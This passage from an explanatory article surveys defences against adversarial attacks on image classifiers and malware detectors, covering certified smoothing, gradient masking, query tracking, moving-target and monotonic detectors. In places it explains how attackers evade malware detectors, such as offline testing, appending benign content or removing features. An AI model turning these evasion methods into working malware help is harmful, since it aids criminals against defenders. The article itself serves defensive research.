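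They also found that a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee equally good protection against black-box attacks. One highly ranked model combines a robust network with an ordinary one to preserve accuracy. Several attacks that used ordinary substitute models succeeded more often against it than against older models with basic adversarial training, probably because its ordinary network resembled the substitutes.

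### A guarantee from noisy copies

Robust accuracy measures only how well a classifier withstands particular attacks, whereas randomized smoothing proves that no change to a picture below a certain size can alter its label. The service makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh normally distributed noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise is meant to let the defender calculate how large a change the label can withstand, not to confuse the attacker's queries.

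Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius in the L2 norm is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1,

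R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a small change to a picture shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the underlying classifier's boundary is flat, with 90% of the copies on the "pistol" side, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. After a move of length r, the share of "pistol" votes is Φ(1.28 − r/0.5).

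| Distance moved | "Pistol" votes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

Any other classifier that starts with the same vote keeps at least this share at every distance, so the majority can't change within 0.64. No search can find an adversarial example with an L2 perturbation below a valid certified radius. This holds however many queries HopSkipJump makes, and even if the attacker has a complete copy of the model.

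### Where the guarantee stops

A radius of 0.64 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about three brightness levels in a CIFAR-10 picture and by less than half a level in a 224-by-224 photograph. HopSkipJump's median untargeted change on an ordinary ImageNet network was 0.84 after 20,000 queries, which is nearly invisible but would still fall outside the radius.

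The guarantee also depends on the norm. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels stays within the usual L-infinity limit but gives an L2 distance of 1.74. When every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers the result only if that amount is below about three levels. It offers no useful protection against shifting or rotating the picture, because either can produce a very large L2 distance.

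A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a pistol for a chair, the wrong label can still have a certified radius. An image can also have one after an attacker has altered it by much more than the original's radius. An operator therefore can't treat a large certified radius on an uploaded image as evidence that nobody has altered the image.

The service has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies and allow for sampling error. If σ = 0.5 and every copy gets the same label, the service can certify, with 99.9% confidence, a radius of 0.75 from 100 copies, 1.23 from 1,000 and 1.60 from 10,000. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per picture. At 1,000 copies per picture, a million uploads a day would need a billion classifications.

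*LipNeXt*, which proposes a rival method, also calls smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses because a small share of smoothing's certificates, usually below 0.1%, may be wrong. That risk matters much less for the marketplace than the many changes outside the certified radius.

A service can save computation by using fewer copies for everyday answers than for certification, but the vote is then less reliable. In the worst case in the table, a picture at a distance of 0.50 gets 61% of the votes for "pistol", and a vote over 100 copies would give the wrong answer about 1% of the time. A seller who keeps uploading could eventually get a wrong answer inside the certified radius. Refusing pictures with a close vote would prevent most of these mistakes, but would also block some uploads from honest sellers.

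Strong noise also reduces ordinary accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is half the full brightness range, and a classifier trained only on clean pictures will misclassify many of the copies. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it hides more detail, which makes the vote less decisive. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the common remedy of removing the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it.

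*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the denoiser misestimates the noise and gives the classifier images unlike its training images. Training the classifier to handle these errors improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The method in *LipNeXt* avoids voting by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin 0.5 − 0.1·x1 − 0.2·x2 changes by at most 0.224 per unit of L2 distance. It starts at 0.5, so the label cannot change within a distance of 0.5/0.224, or 2.24, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. For a deep network, the provable limit on the rate of change is usually much higher than the real rate near a given picture, so the certified radius is smaller than it could be.

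### When useless gradients look like robustness

A model can also appear robust because of gradient masking, where its gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples are still close by. For example, if a classifier first turns each pixel black or white, a tiny change to a grey pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient makes no progress, but a slightly larger change can still push pixels over the threshold and alter the label. Defensive distillation also masked gradients.

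Adversarial training can also lead to masking. The network can reduce its training loss by making the ten-step attack fail, without moving the boundary very far. According to *Auto-ART*, later researchers found masking under some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary and robust accuracy.

Decision-based attacks help expose gradient masking because they never use the gradient. An attacker with full access can also run any label-only attack, so the strongest white-box attack must be at least as strong as any label-only one. If a label-only attack succeeds more often than a gradient attack under the same limit, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples and the robustness estimate based on it is too high. HopSkipJump slightly outperformed a white-box attack on one adversarially trained MNIST model, and Square Attack, which also needs no gradients,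 did far better than a gradient attack on another.

A failed label-only attack is much weaker evidence. A defender who tested the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only with SignFlip would see a 4% success rate, although AutoAttack reaches 44%. Because a single attack can miss weaknesses, AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, retested more than 50 defended models, they found that most of the original robustness estimates were over ten percentage points too high.

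Attackers can also work around a masked gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that replaces the part of the model that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating the gradient. For the black-and-white classifier, an attacker could treat the conversion step as if it left the pixels unchanged. A standard set of attacks won't always include the right approximation for a new defence. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest it has overestimated a model's robustness.

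## Which defences suit malware detectors?

The best defence for a malware detector depends partly on where the detector runs. A cloud service receives every file an attacker submits, so it can track queries and limit accounts. If the detector is an antivirus program on the customer's machine, an attacker can install a copy, disconnect it from the internet and test thousands of variants without the vendor seeing any of them. Query tracking and account limits then have no effect, so the model itself has to resist the attack.

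Microsoft describes testing malware offline as the traditional way to get past antivirus software, and some criminals offer this testing as a service. Microsoft now runs many of its detection models in the cloud. The software on the customer's machine sends a description of a new file to Microsoft's servers, which classify it immediately, so attackers must either test where Microsoft can watch them or release malware without knowing whether it will be detected. A computer without an internet connection still depends on its local detector.

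### Tracking queries to a malware detector

Similarity tracking works less well for programs than for images, because a malware author can add hundreds of harmless features at once and make two versions of the same malware look very different. *MalProtect*, by Aqib Rashid and Jose Such, therefore combines several warning signs:

- **Distance:** how many features differ between the new file and the most similar earlier one.
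- **Shared features:** the largest number of features that the new file has in common with any earlier one.
- **Number of features:** whether the file has unusually many, compared with the training data and with recent queries.
- **Unusual combinations:** how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the file's features. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it does this poorly for inputs unlike its training data.

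Suppose two ordinary programs differ in 100 features on average and share 20. An attacker submits a password stealer with 30 features, then a version with 90 features added. The distance between the two versions is 90, which looks normal, but they share all 30 original features, 50% more than average, because the malware needs them to work.

A small model, either logistic regression or a neural network, learns from simulated attacks how to weigh these signs. If it detects an attack, the service returns "malware" regardless of what the classifier predicts. MalProtect compares queries from all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker.

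Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android apps, AndroZoo and Drebin, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The attackers saw only labels and copied features from benign programs. Against attackers who also knew the training data, MalProtect cut average evasion from a peak of 84% to 13% on AndroZoo, from 91% to 6% on Drebin and from 94% to 5% on SLEIPNIR. It detected attacks after about six queries, or two on Drebin. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's account-based image defence, adapted to programs, still let attackers succeed 37.5%, 69.9% and 50.3% of the time on the three collections respectively.

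The biggest influence on MalProtect's decisions was how far the autoencoder's reconstruction error for a file exceeded the highest error on any training file. That comparison doesn't use the query history, so much of the protection probably comes from recognising odd files rather than sequences of queries. This helps against attackers who spread out their queries, because MalProtect stored only 10,000 queries in the tests, and a service with a million submissions a day would receive that many in about 14 minutes. But new legitimate software can look odd too. The tests used random splits of each collection, so the low false-positive rates are weak evidence of how MalProtect would treat programs released after training.

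The MalProtect paper also tests an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. This attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed some at each step to make the files look more ordinary. Evasion didn't rise significantly and sometimes fell, probably because the attack removed benign features that were helping the files evade detection. Removing a set share of features is a crude way to use complete knowledge of a defence, so a better attack could succeed more often.

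### Switching between detectors

A moving-target defence changes the model that answers queries, so the attacker has no fixed boundary to search. In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) choose the models more carefully than earlier defences did. They simulate attacks of different strengths on many candidates, including decision trees, neural networks and adversarially trained models. They score each candidate on accuracy, with penalties for false alarms and missed malware. The defender keeps the five best models, or the best of each type, and picks one at random for each query. In one version, a model's probability depends on its rank, so three models would have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another version uses game theory to set the probabilities.

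In the hardest test, every file was an adversarial example that the strongest attacker had prepared on substitute models. StratDef labelled up to 52.6% of them correctly on Drebin and up to 100% on SLEIPNIR, while an ordinary neural network labelled 7% correctly on Drebin. But single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50% on Drebin and 90% on SLEIPNIR. StratDef's protection therefore seems to come mostly from using robust models, and less from switching between them.

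Incremental attacks were harder to stop. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked StratDef, several other moving-target defences and some static ones. An attacker who saw only labels and changed features at random evaded the defences, on average, 72% of the time on Drebin, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90.3% on AndroZoo. Evading most defences took fewer than 100 queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data. StratDef held evasion to about 20% on Drebin. On AndroZoo, it stopped more than 99% of the adversarial examples prepared on substitute models but did much worse against incremental attacks.

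Many of these defences hardly varied their responses. Against most of them, an evasive file that got through once got through in all 100 repeated attempts. Against StratDef, evasive files from the incremental attack got through about 54% of the time on two of the data sets, which is still useful to a criminal who sends the same file to thousands of people.

A detector that runs all the models and flags a file if any of them flags it is harder to evade, as with the image classifiers. On Drebin, however, this raised the false-positive rate to as much as 25%, which would make a detector unusable.

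### Monotonic classifiers

Most attacks on malware detectors only add harmless content. A monotonic classifier makes such additions useless because adding a feature to a file can never lower the file's malice score.

Suppose a detector uses two binary features, where x1 is 1 if a program reads saved browser passwords and x2 is 1 if it has a help menu. An ordinary classifier might learn the score 0.6·x1 − 0.4·x2 and flag any program that scores above 0.5. A monotonic classifier can't give the help menu a negative weight, so suppose its score is just 0.6·x1.

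| Program | x1 | x2 | Ordinary classifier | Monotonic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password stealer | 1 | 0 | 0.6, flagged | 0.6, flagged |
| Password stealer with an added help menu | 1 | 1 | 0.2, accepted | 0.6, flagged |
| Legitimate password manager | 1 | 1 | 0.2, accepted | 0.6, flagged |
| Password stealer that hides how it reads passwords | 0 | 0 | 0, accepted | 0, accepted |

Adding a help menu no longer helps the attacker, however many queries they make and even if they have a copy of the model. However, the classifier now raises a false alarm for the password manager, because it can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. The guarantee doesn't cover the last row, where the attacker has removed a feature instead of adding one.

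Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs. They kept only features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. For example, importing an extra library is easy, but removing one that the malware uses is not. They dropped network addresses and header data, which an attacker can change freely. They also reversed the digital signature feature, so that it equals 1 when a trusted signature is missing, because a signature is easy to remove but hard to get.

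On data from 2011 to 2014, the monotonic detector found 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features found 74.6% at 0.9%. To recover most of the loss, Incer and colleagues combined two stricter detectors, one of them monotonic, and flagged a file if either did. The combination found 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The monotonic detector alone found 56%, and no permitted addition could hide those files, but an attacker could still hide the other 17%.

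Microsoft adopted the same idea in late 2018 and runs monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. According to the company, one of the monotonic models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is good evidence that the method is practical at scale, although the figure doesn't show how many of those attacks were deliberate attempts at evasion.

### What the guarantee leaves out

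Attackers can remove the features that identify malware by replacing a function with an equivalent one, encrypting part of the code or rewriting the malware. An assumption about what is hard for attackers can also fail. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real companies to get trusted certificates for their malware. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates, but Incer and colleagues' detector would lower its score for a file with a signature from a company on its trusted list.

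The features must also be monotonic. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 characters in a file's readable text are percent signs, and the detector treats a high share as suspicious. An attacker can lower the share from 10% to 5% by adding 1,000 other characters, without removing anything. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a monotonic classifier is robust if the attacker's changes can never lower any of its features. They also prove a converse, that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after a suitable transformation of the features.

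They ran eight attacks on 200 detected Windows programs for each detector. The middle column of the table gives the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features, many of which are not monotonic.

| Detector | Malicious file scores higher | Files that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|
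| EMBER, ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features, random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features, monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER features that no sample attack lowered, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

Making the classifier monotonic without changing the features was useless here. Choosing the features carefully mattered more, even for an ordinary random forest. But no proof supports the 100% in the last row, and a new attack might lower features that the sample attacks did not change.

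Byte-level detectors have a similar problem. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) restricted networks to weights of zero or more and reported that this reduced malware evasion to almost 0%. Later studies evaded a MalConv model with such weights by appending content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to the layer that converts bytes into numbers, which prevents the network from being monotonic whatever the sign of its weights.

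### A smaller accuracy cost

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces the drawbacks of monotonicity on Android. Its detector, MalSets, turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number in each position across all the lists. If one feature gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.6), the result is (0.9, 0.6). Adding the second feature can't lower the 0.9. The final score uses only positive weights, so adding a feature can't lower it either.

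MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data, because a general text model converts their names into numbers. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features were new. Using every feature also reduces a basic problem for monotonic detectors, which can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that contains all of its features. This affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it used them all.

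The researchers trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps for retraining each month. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 100.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version, F1 | Monotonic version, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
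| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker with full access to the model evaded the ordinary versions at least 96.5% of the time by adding code from up to 100 places in benign apps. None of the study's five attacks evaded a monotonic version. Without an attacker, MalSets performed about as well as the ordinary boosted trees, though an F1 score of 38.4 still means many missed malicious apps or false alarms. The attacks only added material, so the tests don't cover attacks that remove or disguise code.

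### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training for malware uses the same min-max problem as for images, but the inner search may use only changes that keep the program working. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which attackers could add Windows system functions to a program's feature list but not remove them. A neural network with ordinary training was at least 90% accurate on unaltered files but detected less than 10% of altered malware. The winning team trained its detector on adversarial examples from its own search. Only nine teams took part, and they didn't know which attacks or defences they would face.

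*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) estimates that one full training session would take an average of seven years if its prototype had to build real programs for every step. Its training method therefore alters the reports of what programs did when they ran, using only changes that a real program could produce. This gives the defender an advantage, because training needs only a realistic report, while the attacker needs working malware. The method depends on the altered reports being realistic, which the researchers checked by hand.

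Gimenez and colleagues retrained detectors on 1,033 adversarial examples. About 95% of their attacks then failed, and the detectors separated malicious and benign files as well as before. But the training examples came from the same software package as the test attacks, so the result may not hold for attacks that change files in new ways.

Adversarial training can also cause more false alarms, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier adversarial retraining increased them drastically. The paper proposes training for narrower, provable properties. For example, inserting content into all but one of a PDF's 42 top-level branches must not make a malicious file look benign. Unlike full monotonicity, this requirement applies only to malicious PDFs, so the classifier has more freedom with benign ones.

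### Certificates for edited bytes

Certified detectors adapt randomized smoothing from images to files. *RS-Del* (2023) makes many copies of a file, deletes random bytes from each, classifies each one and takes a vote. Its certificate covers up to a certain number of single-byte insertions, deletions or replacements.

Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability p, and an attacker makes k edits. If deletion removes every byte that differs between the original and altered files, what remains of the two files is identical. This happens with probability pᵏ, so the edits can change the share of "malicious" votes by at most 1 − pᵏ. If the original file gets 99% of the votes, the altered file is still labelled malicious as long as 0.99 − (1 − pᵏ) is above one half.

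| Share of bytes deleted | Bytes left from a file of one million | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 6 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 66 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 673 |

Even when 99.9% of the file is deleted, the guarantee covers fewer than 700 edits, while the attacks on Windows programs described earlier added hundreds of kilobytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also considers certificates from random deletion meaningful only for small edits.

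An alternative is to classify chunks of the file separately and take a majority vote. Suppose a one-megabyte file is split into 20 chunks of 50 kilobytes, with 15 classified as malicious and 5 as benign. An attacker who replaces bytes in up to four chunks can't change the verdict, because the vote would still be at least 11 to 9. The verdict would therefore survive the replacement of any continuous stretch of up to about 150 kilobytes. But if appended chunks also count, an attacker could add 11 benign-looking ones, or 550 kilobytes, and change the verdict to benign by 16 to 15. Inserting bytes near the start could also shift the contents of every later chunk.

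*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to features instead of bytes. It groups related features, hides some and adds noise to others. Gimenez and colleagues object to smoothing for Windows malware because it significantly lowers accuracy and assumes that changes are small. A monotonic detector gives a much more useful guarantee against attackers who only add content, because the guarantee holds however much they add.

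### Layers around the classifier

A behaviour monitor can catch malware that uses added content to get past a static detector. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonic constraint to the log of a running program. New entries can only raise the malice score, so the malware can't lower it by performing harmless actions. The monitor can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold, though the malware may already have done some damage. Malware can also delay its harmful actions, or behave differently when it detects a sandbox.

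Giving less detailed verdicts is a weak defence, since the attackers who evaded the moving-target defences 69% to 90% of the time already saw only "malicious" or "benign". Delaying each verdict by an hour would slow a search, making 100 queries in a row take just over four days. But the attacker could work on many files at once, and customers would have to wait an hour or run new programs unchecked. So far, the case for delay rests on such arithmetic, not on a measured fall in evasion.

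Human review has better support. Incer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detection rose from 72% to 89% when analysts examined a few files that the model selected. Analysts can also supply correct labels for retraining. Without retraining, the monotonic detector from March 2013 found 57% of malware at first but only 44% by June 2014, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. A retrained version found 57% in June 2014, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

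Herzog and colleagues tested whether retraining a detector on evasive apps helps. The attacker altered all the malware, and each month analysts labelled the 400 apps for which the detector's confidence was lowest. In the last column, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was high enough that analysts would not be given the app to label.

| Detector | Attack success, altered apps not used in training | Success, altered apps eligible for review | Success, attacker also avoids review |
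|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| Neural network | 100% | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| MalSets design, not monotonic | 96.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining greatly helped some detectors but did not help the linear one. The F1 score of the non-monotonic version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker avoided review, while MalSets itself, which is monotonic, stayed at 38.4. The non-monotonic version is therefore better when few attackers try to evade detection, and MalSets is better when nearly all of them do, as in this test.

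Learning from submitted files also lets attackers influence the model. They could add malicious-looking features to harmless apps to try to make the detector distrust ordinary software. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this poisoning, so an operator who retrains on submissions needs to check the labels and test each new model on trusted files before using it.
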